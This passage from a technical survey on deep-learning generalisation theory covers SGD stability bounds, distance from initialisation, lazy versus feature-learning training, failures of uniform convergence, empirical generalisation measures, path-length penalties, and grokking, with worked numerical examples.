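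More data does help if the learning rate decreases as n grows. Hardt and colleagues chose it to balance stability against progress in fitting the data. After T steps, the expected test loss of the averaged weights then exceeds the lowest achievable training loss by at most

(DG/√n) × √((n + 2T)/T)

where D is the distance from the starting point to the weights that minimise the training loss. The second factor is 1.73 after one pass and 1.45 after ten, and never falls below 1.41. Extra passes are harmless here because the learning rate gets smaller as T grows. However large T is, the greatest possible path length stays below D√(n/2). Both proofs thus allow SGD a path about √n times as long as the distance to the weights it is compared with.

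Non-convex losses are harder, because a step on a shared example can push the two copies apart by a factor of up to 1 + ηₜβ. If ηₜβ is 0.01 throughout, a difference could grow 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps. *Stability of SGD* (2021) proved that with constant steps and no further assumptions, the exponential growth can really happen. Hardt and colleagues avoid it by requiring learning rates of at most c/t at step t. SGD usually takes many steps before it first meets the swapped example, and by then the learning rate is too small for the difference to grow much. Their bound is proportional to

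T^(βc/(βc + 1)) / n

When βc = 1, this is √T/n, so training for 100 times as many steps makes the bound only 10 times larger.

But such a schedule hardly trains the network. Over 100 passes through 50,000 examples, the learning rates add up to only about 16c. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Optimization with Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Problems* (2022) notes that under this schedule the known optimisation guarantee improves only as 1/log T over T steps, too slowly to combine with the stability bound into a useful limit on the gradient of the expected loss. The paper's own non-convex bounds require far less than one pass over the data, and it leaves training for more than one pass as an open question.

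ReLU networks also break the assumption that gradients change smoothly. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020) showed in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* that SGD can be inherently less stable without this smoothness, even when the loss is convex.

Uniform stability must also hold for every dataset, so for any schedule long enough to memorise random labels, it has the same weakness as a complexity measure that ignores the labels. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) replaced the worst case with an average over datasets and obtained bounds that shrink when the models along SGD's path have low loss, though it still assumes that the overall objective is convex. The loss path kernel of Chen, Huang and colleagues also makes the bound depend on the data, and it has a version for stochastic gradient flow.

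Hardt and colleagues found that networks were more stable in practice than the theory guarantees. They trained pairs of networks on image and text datasets that differed in one example. The distance between the two networks' weights grew more slowly than linearly with the number of steps, even where the proof allows exponential growth. The generalisation gap tended to rise with this distance. Halving the learning rate roughly halved the gap, most clearly on CIFAR-10.

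### Distance and the number of steps

Hardt and colleagues concluded that shorter training improves generalisation, but experiments by Hoffer and colleagues suggested that longer training can help. They trained a 44-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with small batches and with large ones, which had a reputation for generalising badly. With the same number of passes over the data, a batch of 128 takes 32 times as many steps as a batch of 4,096. The large-batch network ended its initial phase of training closer to its starting point and reached a final accuracy of 86.1%, compared with 92.8% for the small-batch network. When they trained the large-batch network for as many steps as the small-batch one, with a learning rate about 5.7 times higher and a modified form of normalisation, its accuracy rose to 93.1%.

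The sum of the learning rates had risen about 180-fold, so a bound proportional to that sum would have ranked the two large-batch runs in the wrong order. The stability theorems are consistent with this, because they give upper limits on the generalisation gap and do not predict test error. But these networks clearly did not owe their accuracy to a small sum of learning rates.

During the initial phase, when the learning rate was high, the distance from initialisation grew like the logarithm of the number of steps for every batch size. Pure noise on a flat loss would make it grow faster, like the square root of the number of steps. Between step 100 and step 10,000, the logarithm doubles while the square root grows tenfold.

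Hoffer and colleagues explained the slow growth by comparing SGD to a random walk over a hilly landscape. If the hills the weights must cross get higher in proportion to the distance d, and the time to cross a hill grows exponentially with its height, then reaching distance d takes about e^d steps. To check the first assumption, they moved the initial weights in random directions and found that the typical change in loss did grow in proportion to the distance.

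The logarithmic growth has a simpler explanation that doesn't involve randomness. Soudry, Hoffer and Srebro later proved that in logistic regression on two separable classes, gradient descent makes the weights grow like log t in a fixed direction. The distance grew the same way in the earlier cross-entropy example, which had no noise. Logarithmic growth is therefore weak evidence for a hilly landscape. However, the logistic regression result describes the end of training, after the model has separated the classes, while Hoffer and colleagues measured the beginning.

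### Noise that never fades

Some training methods add noise on purpose, and this noise remains even when the network fits every example. Whether the noise ends lazy training depends on how the method adds it.

*A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2020) studies gradient descent with weight decay and independent Gaussian noise added to every weight at every step. The network has two layers and is infinitely wide. Its output is α times an average over neurons, so α = 1 is the mean-field scaling and a large α corresponds to lazy training. The initial weights all have variance one.

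The noise moves individual weights a long way. Under noise and decay alone, each weight loses its correlation with its starting value over time, and its typical displacement approaches √2, the typical distance between two independent random draws. In a network with a million weights, the distance from initialisation would approach √2,000,000 ≈ 1,414, while under lazy training without noise it is of order one. Yet the noise restores exactly as much variance as the decay removes, so the distribution of the weights stays the same. The kernel is an average over neurons and depends only on this distribution. If two neurons exchange their weights, both move but the kernel doesn't change.

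Chen, Cao and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, fitting the data moves the distribution only slightly from its initial form throughout training, and the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above half its initial value. The training loss falls exponentially to a small floor caused by the weight decay and noise. Plenk and colleagues found that without noise, weight decay drives an infinitely wide network out of the lazy regime.

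Their generalisation bound also uses the difference between distributions of weights instead of Euclidean distance. If some distribution of weights generates the labels exactly, the network that minimises the regularised objective has a test error of at most order √(D/n), plus a term for chance. Here D is the χ² divergence between that distribution and the initial one, and n is the number of training examples.

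Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, added noise to the targets instead. At every step, they randomly raised or lowered the chosen example's target by σ. Because this noise keeps changing, a network can't memorise it as it can fixed wrong labels, so the error never settles below about σ.

Their network has no activation function. For a neuron with input weights w and output weight a, a step on input x with error r changes the balance between the layers by

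change in (‖w‖² − a²) = η²r²(a²‖x‖² − (w · x)²)

Gradient flow keeps this balance constant, but finite steps change it. The output weights start small and stay small, so the second term dominates and the hidden weights shrink. With ordinary SGD, the shrinking stops once the network fits the data, because r goes to zero. With label noise, the shrinking continues, and for standard Gaussian inputs ‖w‖² falls by a fraction of roughly η²σ² per step. At η = 0.01 and σ = 1, it would halve in about 7,000 steps.

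Zhang, Zhou and colleagues call training lazy as long as every hidden neuron is within 1/√m of its starting weights. They proved that, with high probability, all the neurons have left this range by step

384√(log m) / (σ²η²√m)

The theorem requires a very small learning rate and a target that gets weaker as the network gets wider. Wider networks escape sooner by this definition, mainly because the permitted range is narrower. Once the weights are small, the neurons turn towards the target direction, as they do after a small initialisation. The proof for this second phase leaves out the noise.

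A wide residual network trained on 64 CIFAR-10 images without label noise closely followed its linear approximation. When trained with label noise, the network departed from that approximation and its first-layer weights shrank. On the full dataset, label noise raised the test accuracy of a smaller residual network by about 1.5 percentage points.

The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they define laziness differently. The neurons of Chen, Cao and colleagues also move much further than 1/√m, so by the other paper's definition they would have escaped the lazy regime, even though the kernel stays close to its initial value. The dynamics also differ. In Chen, Cao and colleagues' setting, independent noise on each weight replaces the variance that weight decay removes. Label noise reaches the weights only through the error, and nothing restores the length that the hidden weights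 lose, so their distribution changes and the kernel changes with it. Chen, Cao and colleagues also work in the limit of infinitely small steps, where their added noise stays finite. Label noise shrinks the hidden weights by order η² per step, and a fixed training time contains about 1/η steps, so the total shrinkage is of order η and would disappear in that limit.

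## Does the distance travelled predict test error in real networks?

Few working networks meet the conditions of these theorems, but distance from initialisation might still be a good practical guide to test error. To be one, it would have to rise and fall with test error when the network's width, the amount of training data or the training settings change. In experiments, it does so when the width of fully connected networks changes, but not when the amount of data changes. When other settings change, distance often moves in the opposite direction to test error.

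### Wider networks

In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (2018), Neyshabur, Li and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks with between 8 and 32,768 hidden neurons on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 128 neurons were enough to fit the training data perfectly, yet much wider networks had lower test error. Their hidden weights also moved a shorter distance during training. In small networks, training left the neurons' weights almost perpendicular to their initial direction, while in the largest networks it barely changed their direction.

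In the earlier counting argument, which held the output weights fixed, the total distance did not depend on width. Neyshabur and colleagues also trained the output weights. They suggest that a very wide random hidden layer contains so many features that the output layer can do most of the fitting, leaving less to the hidden weights.

Nagarajan and Kolter found similar results in networks with four hidden layers. The distance stayed constant or fell as they widened the network, apart from a slight rise at very large widths. They also explained why one should measure distance from the initial weights rather than from zero. Before training, the weights between two hidden layers of 10,000 neurons typically have a total length of about 100, and this length grows with width. But the generalisation gap is tiny at that point, because the training data have not yet influenced the network.

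Neyshabur and colleagues turned their observation into a generalisation bound for two-layer networks. It multiplies the length of the output weights by the distance the hidden weights moved, and adds terms for the initial weights and the width. Unlike the earlier bounds they compared it with, it fell as the networks widened, but it was still vacuous by a large margin.

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, replaced that product with the path norm of the displacement:

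κ = Σⱼ |vⱼ| ‖wⱼ − wⱼ(0)‖

Here vⱼ is the output weight of neuron j, and wⱼ(0) and wⱼ are its input weights before and after training. For a network with one output, inputs of length one and a loss that changes no faster than the output, the generalisation gap is at most of order

‖v‖√(A/n) + κ/√n + a term for chance

up to factors that grow only logarithmically with width. A is the sum of the neurons' squared initial activations, averaged over the training inputs. The first term allows for the noise that the output weights could fit using the initial random features. It can itself grow with width if the initial weights are large enough, although Lei and Xie argue that A does not grow under the standard initialisation they use.

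The path norm κ is at most the length of the output weights times the distance moved. Suppose 10,000 neurons each have an output weight of 0.01, so the output weights have length 1. If only one neuron moves, by 1, the distance is 1 but κ is only 0.01. If every neuron moves by 0.01, the distance and κ are both 1. The new bound therefore improves on the old one when a few neurons with small output weights account for most of the movement, but not when the movement is spread evenly, as in the idealised lazy picture.

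Lei and Xie also proved a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks whose hidden weights lie within a given distance of their initial values. This bound matches their upper bound up to a logarithmic factor, so a much better guarantee would require more information about the trained network than this distance and the length of the output weights.

They tested the bound on two easy problems, telling the digit 1 from 7 in MNIST and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. The largest network had 262,144 hidden neurons and more than 200 million weights, and was trained on 13,007 images. The bound stayed below 1 at every width, whereas none of the earlier bounds in the comparison did so in all settings. This is an advance for networks of that size, but the guarantee is weak, because guessing between two classes already gives an error of 0.5. Training could stop as soon as the training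 error fell below 10%, which helps keep the distance short. The experiments varied only the width, so they do not show whether the bound falls at the same rate as test error when there is more training data.

### More data, longer distance

Distance predicts test error worst when the amount of training data varies. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments on networks with four hidden layers, the distance grew roughly as n^0.25 to n^0.4, where n is the number of correctly labelled examples. It grew further when they corrupted some of the labels.

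In the lazy regime, the distance travelled must grow somewhat as training examples are added, because an extra example can only rule out some of the weights that fit the data. Gradient flow ends at the nearest remaining solution, which is therefore at least as far from the starting weights as before.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how this affects generalisation bounds. They trained a five-layer network of width 1,024 on MNIST, using SGD with one example per step. They stopped training when the output for the correct class exceeded every other output by at least 10 on 99% of the examples. The last column below shows the effect of using ten times as many examples, calculated from their growth rates.

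| Quantity | Growth with n | Effect of ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from initialisation | at least n^0.4 | × 2.5 or more |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | n | × 10 |
| Two published generalisation bounds | at least n^0.68 | × 4.8 or more |
| Test error | n^−0.43 | × 0.37 |

The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. Bounds for deep networks multiply these norms together, because each layer can amplify a change in the layer before it. They then multiply the result by a measure of distance and divide by √n. Here the numerator grew faster than √n, so the bounds rose while the test error fell.

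With R growing like n^0.4, a simple R/√n bound would shrink only like n^−0.1. Halving the bound would take about 1,000 times as much data, while five times as much was enough to halve the test error.

Nagarajan and Kolter also trained networks from the same initial weights on two separate datasets and measured the distance between the results, in case the trained networks lay close to each other but far from the start. That distance grew much as the distance from initialisation had. The distance from initialisation also grew under squared loss, so the endless growth of outputs under cross-entropy was not the only cause. The bounds did improve with larger batches.

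### When uniform convergence fails

Bounds based on Rademacher complexity rely on uniform convergence, which means that training error and test error are close for every function in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter shrank the class as far as possible, keeping only the classifiers that training produces on typical datasets. They constructed a case in which even this class gives a nearly vacuous bound.

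In their example, each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise consists of D independent Gaussian numbers with variance 32/D, where D is much larger than n. A linear classifier starts with its weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 to increase y times the output on every training example. The signal weights become 2nu, and the noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label.

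With 1,000 examples and D = 1,000,000, the output times the correct label is as follows. A positive total means a correct classification.

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | typically within about 1 of zero | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier is right on about 99.996% of new examples, but it gets every example wrong in S′, a copy of its training set S with all the noise negated. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ was as likely to be the training set as S.

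Uniform convergence requires this classifier's error on S′ to be close to its test error, but the two differ by almost 1. A bound may exclude a small share δ of unlucky datasets, but it has to exclude the same ones for every classifier. Every dataset is the reversed partner of another, so avoiding the problem would mean excluding one of each pair, or half of all datasets. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that for δ up to ¼ and large enough D, every uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − ε, although the test error is below ε. The weights in this example travel about 6√n, so R/√n doesn't shrink with more data either.

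Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons. They trained it to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1. It learned this well, and its test error fell like 1/√n. To build the bad dataset, they moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label. In experiments, the trained network misclassified all of these points, even when there were about 60,000, though they did not prove that this must happen. They conjecture that deep networks generally learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny distortions around the training points, too small to affect many new examples.

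The argument applies only to two-sided bounds, which also limit how far the training error can exceed the test error. In the linear example, the classifier does much worse on S′ than on new data, which a generalisation guarantee doesn't need to rule out. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that a one-sided bound would avoid the problem, but they point out that existing proof techniques are in effect two-sided. A proof also can't take for granted that every classifier in the reduced class has low test error, because the bound is supposed to establish that.

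Another reply is to apply uniform convergence to a simpler classifier and then bound the difference between that classifier and the trained one. In the linear example, deleting the noise weights leaves a classifier with few weights. It has a good bound and agrees with the original on nearly all new inputs. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy developed this approach in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2019), using an example inspired by this one. Their approach makes uniform convergence usable as one step of a proof, though not as a direct bound on the trained classifier.

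The argument is consistent with the classical result that a classification problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that learnability concerns every possible data distribution, while the example concerns one algorithm on one distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

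### Comparing thousands of networks

A measure that is useless in a proof can still predict which of two networks has the smaller generalisation gap. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested how well more than 40 measures do this. They chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters (the settings fixed before training) and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. All the networks were trained to about the same loss, so a measure could not predict the gap just by reflecting how well each network fitted the training data. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000 networks.

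They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means the network with the higher value of the measure always has the larger gap, and a score of 0 is no better than guessing. To isolate the effect of each hyperparameter, they also compared networks that differed only in that setting.

| Setting that differs | Distance from initialisation | Path norm | Sharpness |
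|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | −0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Dropout | −0.83 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate | −0.72 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Depth | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Optimiser | −0.21 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Weight decay | −0.67 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Width | −0.17 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Average of the seven | −0.34 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| All pairs of networks | −0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

The path norm here is the ordinary one, measured from zero. Its score for dropout, a method that randomly switches off neurons during training, is unreliable, since another table in the same paper gives −0.19. Sharpness is high if a change that is small relative to the size of the weights can raise the training error to 10%. This version of sharpness was the best measure in the study.

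Distance predicted the generalisation gap worse than random guessing, because the network that had travelled further had the larger gap in only about 37% of all pairs. The learning rate helps explain this. Higher learning rates usually reduced the gap, and the score of −0.72 means that they usually increased the distance too. Hoffer and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with large batches. Dropout also reduced the gap while increasing the distance. Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because distance was still negatively correlated with the gap among networks trained without it.

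The result for width seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which wider networks travelled less. Parameter count also scored −0.17, which suggests that distance usually grew with width in these convolutional networks. The earlier finding may therefore not extend beyond fully connected networks.

### Correlation and cause

On SVHN, distance had a correlation of 0.18 across all pairs of networks, but its average correlation over the seven settings was −0.22. The positive figure came mainly from depth, where the correlation was 0.89. Jiang and colleagues similarly warn that on CIFAR-10, a measure that reflected only a network's depth and was otherwise random would score 0.36 across all pairs but average only 0.11 over the settings.

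Even a high average would not prove that distance affects generalisation, because a higher learning rate might increase the distance and improve generalisation through separate mechanisms. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a test based on conditional independence. It measures how much information the ranking of two networks by distance gives about their ranking by generalisation gap when the values of up to two hyperparameters are fixed. The score ranges from 0, for no information, to 1, and the final score is the lowest over all choices of which hyperparameters to fix.

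Distance scored 0.013, the path norm 0.024 and sharpness 0.054. For comparison, the true gap with random noise of five percentage points added scored 0.050. The test ignores the direction of the relationship, so consistently wrong predictions also raise distance's score. The test also assumes that hyperparameters affect the gap only through some measurable property of the network. Jiang and colleagues call their method only a small step towards establishing causes.

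It is difficult to test the effect of distance directly, because an experiment would have to change the distance and nothing else. Adding a penalty on distance also changes how easily the network trains, and nobody can switch off whatever regularisation SGD already provides. Changing the weights after training can be uninformative too. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, give the example of a linear classifier whose error bound depends on the length of its weights. Multiplying all the weights by ten makes the bound worse but changes no prediction. The length of the weights reflects how the algorithm responded to the data, and can be informative about test error without causing it.

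Dziugaite and colleagues also objected to averaging. If a measure ranks networks correctly in 95 of 100 settings and always wrongly in the other five, its average error is only 5%, but a theory based on it is false in those five. They therefore judged each measure by its worst case. They tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, changing one thing at a time (learning rate, width, depth, dataset or number of training examples) and training each configuration from ten random seeds. They discarded comparisons in which the difference in generalisation gap was too small to distinguish from noise.

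Each of the 24 measures consistently predicted the wrong direction in at least one setting. Most predicted the effect of changing the amount of data well, but some based on the size of the weights rose with more data, mostly in small, shallow networks. The effect of width was hard to test because only 328 of about 4,000 comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise.

Norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed, which is hard to reconcile with the poor score for distance in the earlier study. The two studies used different ranges of settings, and most of the earlier networks used dropout while none of the later ones did. A measure's success therefore depends heavily on which networks are compared.

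### The shape of the path

Another group of measures describes the shape of the path late in training, when SGD moves around near a solution. Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021) estimate the path's fractal dimension in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*. One way to do this is to record k points on the path, join them with the shortest tree of straight lines, and see how the tree's total length grows with k. The length levels off for points along a smooth curve and grows like √k for points that fill a flat surface. Faster growth means a higher dimension.

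Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the distance but not this dimension. In their experiments, networks with a higher dimension tended to have a larger generalisation gap. But Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* that differences in hyperparameters confounded this correlation, a problem that also affects distance. The dimension also failed to predict the gap for networks trained from poor initial weights.

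## What does path length tell us once the network learns features?

The distance the weights move equals the size of the learned function only while the kernel stays fixed. Learning features changes the kernel, so no single kernel can be used to measure that size.

A model with two weights and output f(x) = θ₁θ₂x shows that path length need not equal the RKHS norm of the learned function when the kernel changes during training. Its kernel is (θ₁² + θ₂²)xx′. Suppose it starts at (1, 0), where the output is zero, and has one training example, x = 1 with target 1. Gradient flow ends at (1.272, 0.786), and the kernel grows by a factor of 2.24 on the way. The learned function is f(x) = x, whose RKHS norm is 1 under the initial kernel but 0.67 under the final one. The weights end 0.832 from their start after a path of length 0.843, so neither the distance nor the path length equals either norm.

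One can still bound the complexity of all networks within a given distance of the initial weights, as both Neyshabur and colleagues and Lei and Xie did. But the distance then only limits what the network could have learned.

### Penalising distance changes the result

In the lazy regime, a very weak penalty on the squared distance from initialisation makes almost no difference to where training ends, because gradient flow already ends at the nearest weights that fit the data. Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, proved that when the network learns features, the penalised solution does not approach the end point of gradient flow even as the penalty goes to zero.

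Gradient flow moves the weights only in directions that change the training outputs. In the lazy regime these directions stay the same, so the weights remain on a flat surface that also contains the straight line back to the start. When features change, the directions turn, the surface curves, and the straight line points partly out of it. The penalty pulls the weights along this line, and the part of the pull that points out of the surface moves them without changing any training output. Because the training loss doesn't counteract that part, even a tiny penalty eventually moves the weights away from where gradient flow left them.

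The two-weight model shows the effect, and a linear model shows how it disappears. Both have the same training example as before.

| Training | θ₁θ₂x, starting at (1, 0) | (θ₁ + θ₂)x, starting at (0.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (1.272, 0.786) | (1, 0) |
| Tiny penalty on distance from the start | (1.380, 0.725) | (1, 0) |
| Tiny weight decay | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The drift is harmless here because all these weights compute the same function, f(x) = x. In a larger network, two sets of weights can agree on every training example but disagree on new inputs, so drifting from one to the other can change the test error. The drift doesn't happen from every starting point. If the non-linear model starts at (0.5, 0.5), all three methods end at (1, 1) by symmetry, even though the kernel grows fourfold.

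### Geodesic distance and path length

Whittle and colleagues replace the straight-line distance with the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path within the curved surface. They derive it by finding the least energy needed to move the network's training outputs to given values, using only the directions available to gradient flow. In the lazy regime, this energy is the squared RKHS norm, and the geodesic distance equals the straight-line distance. Their full penalty adds the squared distance from the surface, measured along weights that give the same training outputs. As the penalty's strength goes to zero, the solution approaches the end point of gradient flow.

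Geodesic distance is too expensive to compute for a large network, whereas path length needs only a running total. For exact gradient flow, the three measures satisfy

distance² ≤ geodesic distance² ≤ path length²

In the non-linear example with one training point, the surface is the curve that the weights follow, so the geodesic distance equals the path length. The squared distance is 0.692, while the squared geodesic distance and squared path length are both 0.710. In the earlier lazy example with eigenvalues 4 and 0.25, the surface is flat, so the squared distance and squared geodesic distance are both 4.25, while the squared path length is 5.20. Path length can therefore exceed the geodesic distance simply because the network learns some patterns faster than others.

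A penalty on squared path length pushes directly against the weights' current motion, so it can slow them but not change their direction. With strength λ, it halts training when the slope of the loss has fallen to 2λ times the path length so far. Under gradient flow, this is a form of early stopping. Whittle and colleagues show that an estimate of the noise in the targets can determine when to stop, without a separate validation set.

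They tested the three penalties on pretrained networks, where drift could destroy useful features. They trained the image classifier ResNet-18 to predict ages from face photographs in the UTKFace dataset, and the language model DistilBERT to predict the scores of Yelp reviews. All the penalised runs also used early stopping. With strong penalties, weight decay and the penalty on distance raised the test error sharply, while the penalty on path length raised it only mildly. With weak penalties, all three performed about equally well.

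The theory assumes gradient flow, smooth activations, a single output and more weights than examples. It also requires the singular values of J to stay between two positive constants, both along the training path and near the weights that fit the data. Whittle and colleagues checked these bounds empirically along training paths. Their theorems show which weights each penalty selects, but not that a short path leads to low test error.

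### A bound based on gradients along the path

A generalisation bound that allows the kernel to change comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*. It uses the loss path kernel of Chen, Huang and colleagues, which for two examples z and z′ and a loss ℓ is

K_T(z, z′) = ∫₀ᵀ ∇ℓ(θ(t), z) · ∇ℓ(θ(t), z′) dt

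T is the training time, which equals the learning rate times the number of steps. The new proof no longer needs the paths for every possible dataset, because it shows that similar datasets produce similar paths. If two datasets differ in one example, the weights after time t differ by at most (2G/(βn))(e^(βt) − 1), where G bounds the length of each example's gradient and β bounds how fast that gradient changes with the weights. The loss path kernels are then similar too, so the proof can use the kernel from the actual training run in place of the others.

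The rest follows the Rademacher argument for a fixed kernel, with K_T in place of the NTK. The squared RKHS norm is now the average of K_T over all pairs of training examples. That average equals the integral of the squared length of the training-loss gradient, which under gradient flow is the drop in training loss L. Doubling the complexity gives the main term:

Γ = (2/n) × √(L(θ₀) − L(θ_T)) × √(Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ ‖∇ℓᵢ‖² dt)

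With probability at least 1 − δ, the generalisation gap is at most

Γ + ε + 3√(log(4n/δ)/(2n))

for losses between 0 and 1. The remainder ε covers the differences between kernels from different datasets, and it grows with training time. For non-convex losses, it is at most of the order of the smaller of e^(T/2)/n^(3/4) and √(T/n). Leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Training time T | Order of the remainder | Value for n = 10,000 |
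|---|---|---|
| constant | n^(−3/4) | 0.001 |
| log √n | n^(−1/2) | 0.01 |
| √n | n^(−1/4) | 0.1 |
| n | constant | 1 |

If the loss is strongly convex, the remainder is smaller for long training, of order n^(−1/4) when T is proportional to n.

Γ adds up the squared lengths of the individual gradients, so it is not a path length, which adds up the length of the average gradient. Suppose a model outputs αw, starts at w = 0 and trains on 100 identical examples with target 1, under the loss ¼(αw − 1)². The weight travels a distance of 1 if α = 1 and 0.1 if α = 10. But Γ is 0.05 in both cases, because the gradients are larger when α = 10 but last for a shorter time. Γ's advantage over raw distance is that it doesn't depend on α in this example.

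Γ can also grow after the weights have practically stopped changing. If α = 1 and ten of the 100 targets are −1 instead, the weight settles at the average target, 0.8, and its path length stays at 0.8. The individual gradients never vanish, because the model can't fit both groups of targets, so Γ rises from 0.08 at T = 10 to 0.76 at T = 1,000.

There is a connection in one direction. The speed limit of Seroussi and colleagues also applies to path length, so the drop in loss is at least the squared path length divided by T. Since the average squared length of the individual gradients is at least the squared length of their average, it follows that

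Γ ≥ 2 × path length² / (T√n)

A long path covered in a short time therefore forces Γ up. A short path guarantees nothing about Γ.

### The lazy and single-index cases

Chen, Wang and colleagues show that, for a fixed kernel, targets of ±1 and initial outputs of zero, Γ is at most √(K_max/n) times the distance from initialisation, where K_max is the largest diagonal entry of the kernel. This is half the main term of Arora and colleagues' bound for the same network. However, the remainder undermines the comparison. With a loss averaged over the examples, fitting the slowest pattern takes a time of order n/λ_min, and the remainder no longer shrinks by then unless λ_min grows with n.

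Another of their results applies even if the NTK changes, as long as its eigenvalues stay between λ_min and λ_max. For the same targets and initial outputs, its upper bound on Γ after long training is √(2λ_max/λ_min). This is at least 1.41, so the bound is vacuous by then, though it is smaller early in training.

The bound is more informative for a single-index model, whose target depends on the input through one unknown direction. Chen, Wang and colleagues considered a two-layer network that first learns this direction and then its output weights. In d dimensions, with a suitable penalty on the output weights, Γ is at most of order

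(d^(s/2 + 2) / n)^(1/4)

up to logarithms, where s measures how hard it is to detect the direction. Γ goes to zero if n grows faster than d^(s/2 + 2), whereas their corresponding bound for a fixed kernel does not. The fourth root makes progress slow, though. For d = 100 and s = 2, bringing the expression down to 0.1 takes 10 billion examples.

### How well the bound tracks real networks

In their main test of gradient flow, Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 400 hidden neurons on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs, using full-batch gradient descent and logistic loss. Γ rose and then levelled off, much like the generalisation gap. Both also increased as they replaced more labels with random ones. A published bound based on the norms of the layers came to 12,557.3 after training, while Γ stayed far smaller.

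The comparison covers only Γ, which is one part of the guarantee. The network trained for 8,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, so T = 80 and √(T/n) is about 0.14 before constants. The confidence term adds 0.12 at δ = 0.05. The theorem also assumes that the loss has an upper limit, which the logistic loss lacks.

They derived a similar bound for a continuous version of SGD, with a remainder of order T/√n, and computed its main term for ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR-10. The main term again followed the gap during training, including during later overfitting, and ResNet-34 gave similar results. This is encouraging, but following one network over time is easier than ranking different networks by test error, which distance failed to do in the study by Jiang and colleagues. Γ also cannot follow a gap that narrows under gradient flow, because the drop in loss and the integral of squared gradients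 can only grow, so Γ never decreases.

### When test error falls long after the fit

The gap does narrow in grokking, when a network generalises long after memorising its training data. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) proposed that this delay occurs because training changes from lazy to adaptive.

The paper's main example is a two-layer network with fixed output weights and activation h + (ε/2)h², trained on the target ½(β · x)². The target is quadratic, but the initial kernel is strongly biased towards linear functions. In D dimensions, its eigenvalues are 1/D for linear functions and 2ε/D² for quadratic ones. With D = 100 and ε = 0.5, these are 0.01 and 0.0001, so kernel regression would need about 10,000 examples to learn the target, while a network that learns features can do so with far fewer.

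The network first relied heavily on linear functions to fit the data, which lowered the training loss but raised the test loss. After one or two thousand passes over the data, its neurons began to align with β, and the test loss fell. Multiplying the output by a larger α, which makes training lazier, delayed this fall further, while a small enough α removed the delay. Lowering ε, so that the initial kernel suited the task less well, also lengthened the delay but led to a lower final test loss, because the network had to learn better features. Grokking also required a dataset large enough for the network to learn the target eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fell together.

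Kumar and colleagues trained without weight decay, and the length of the weight vector increased while the test loss fell. This counts against explanations of grokking in which the weights must shrink. In the lazier networks they trained, the weight vector moved less relative to its initial length and the final test loss was higher, the opposite of what you would expect from a simple distance bound.

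Under gradient flow with squared loss, the weights stop moving if the training loss reaches exactly zero. Without weight decay, late improvement therefore depends on a small remaining training error, and the speed limit sets a minimum delay. If the loss has fallen to 0.001 and the weights still have to move a distance of 1, this takes a time of at least 1²/0.001 = 1,000.

Weight decay can keep the weights moving even after a perfect fit. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) proved that under gradient flow with very weak weight decay of strength λ, the weights first follow almost the same path as without weight decay, until they reach a set of points where the training loss is flat. After a time of order 1/λ, they drift along this set towards points where the weights are smaller. The proof assumes that the path without weight decay stays bounded, which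 excludes classification problems that the network can separate perfectly.

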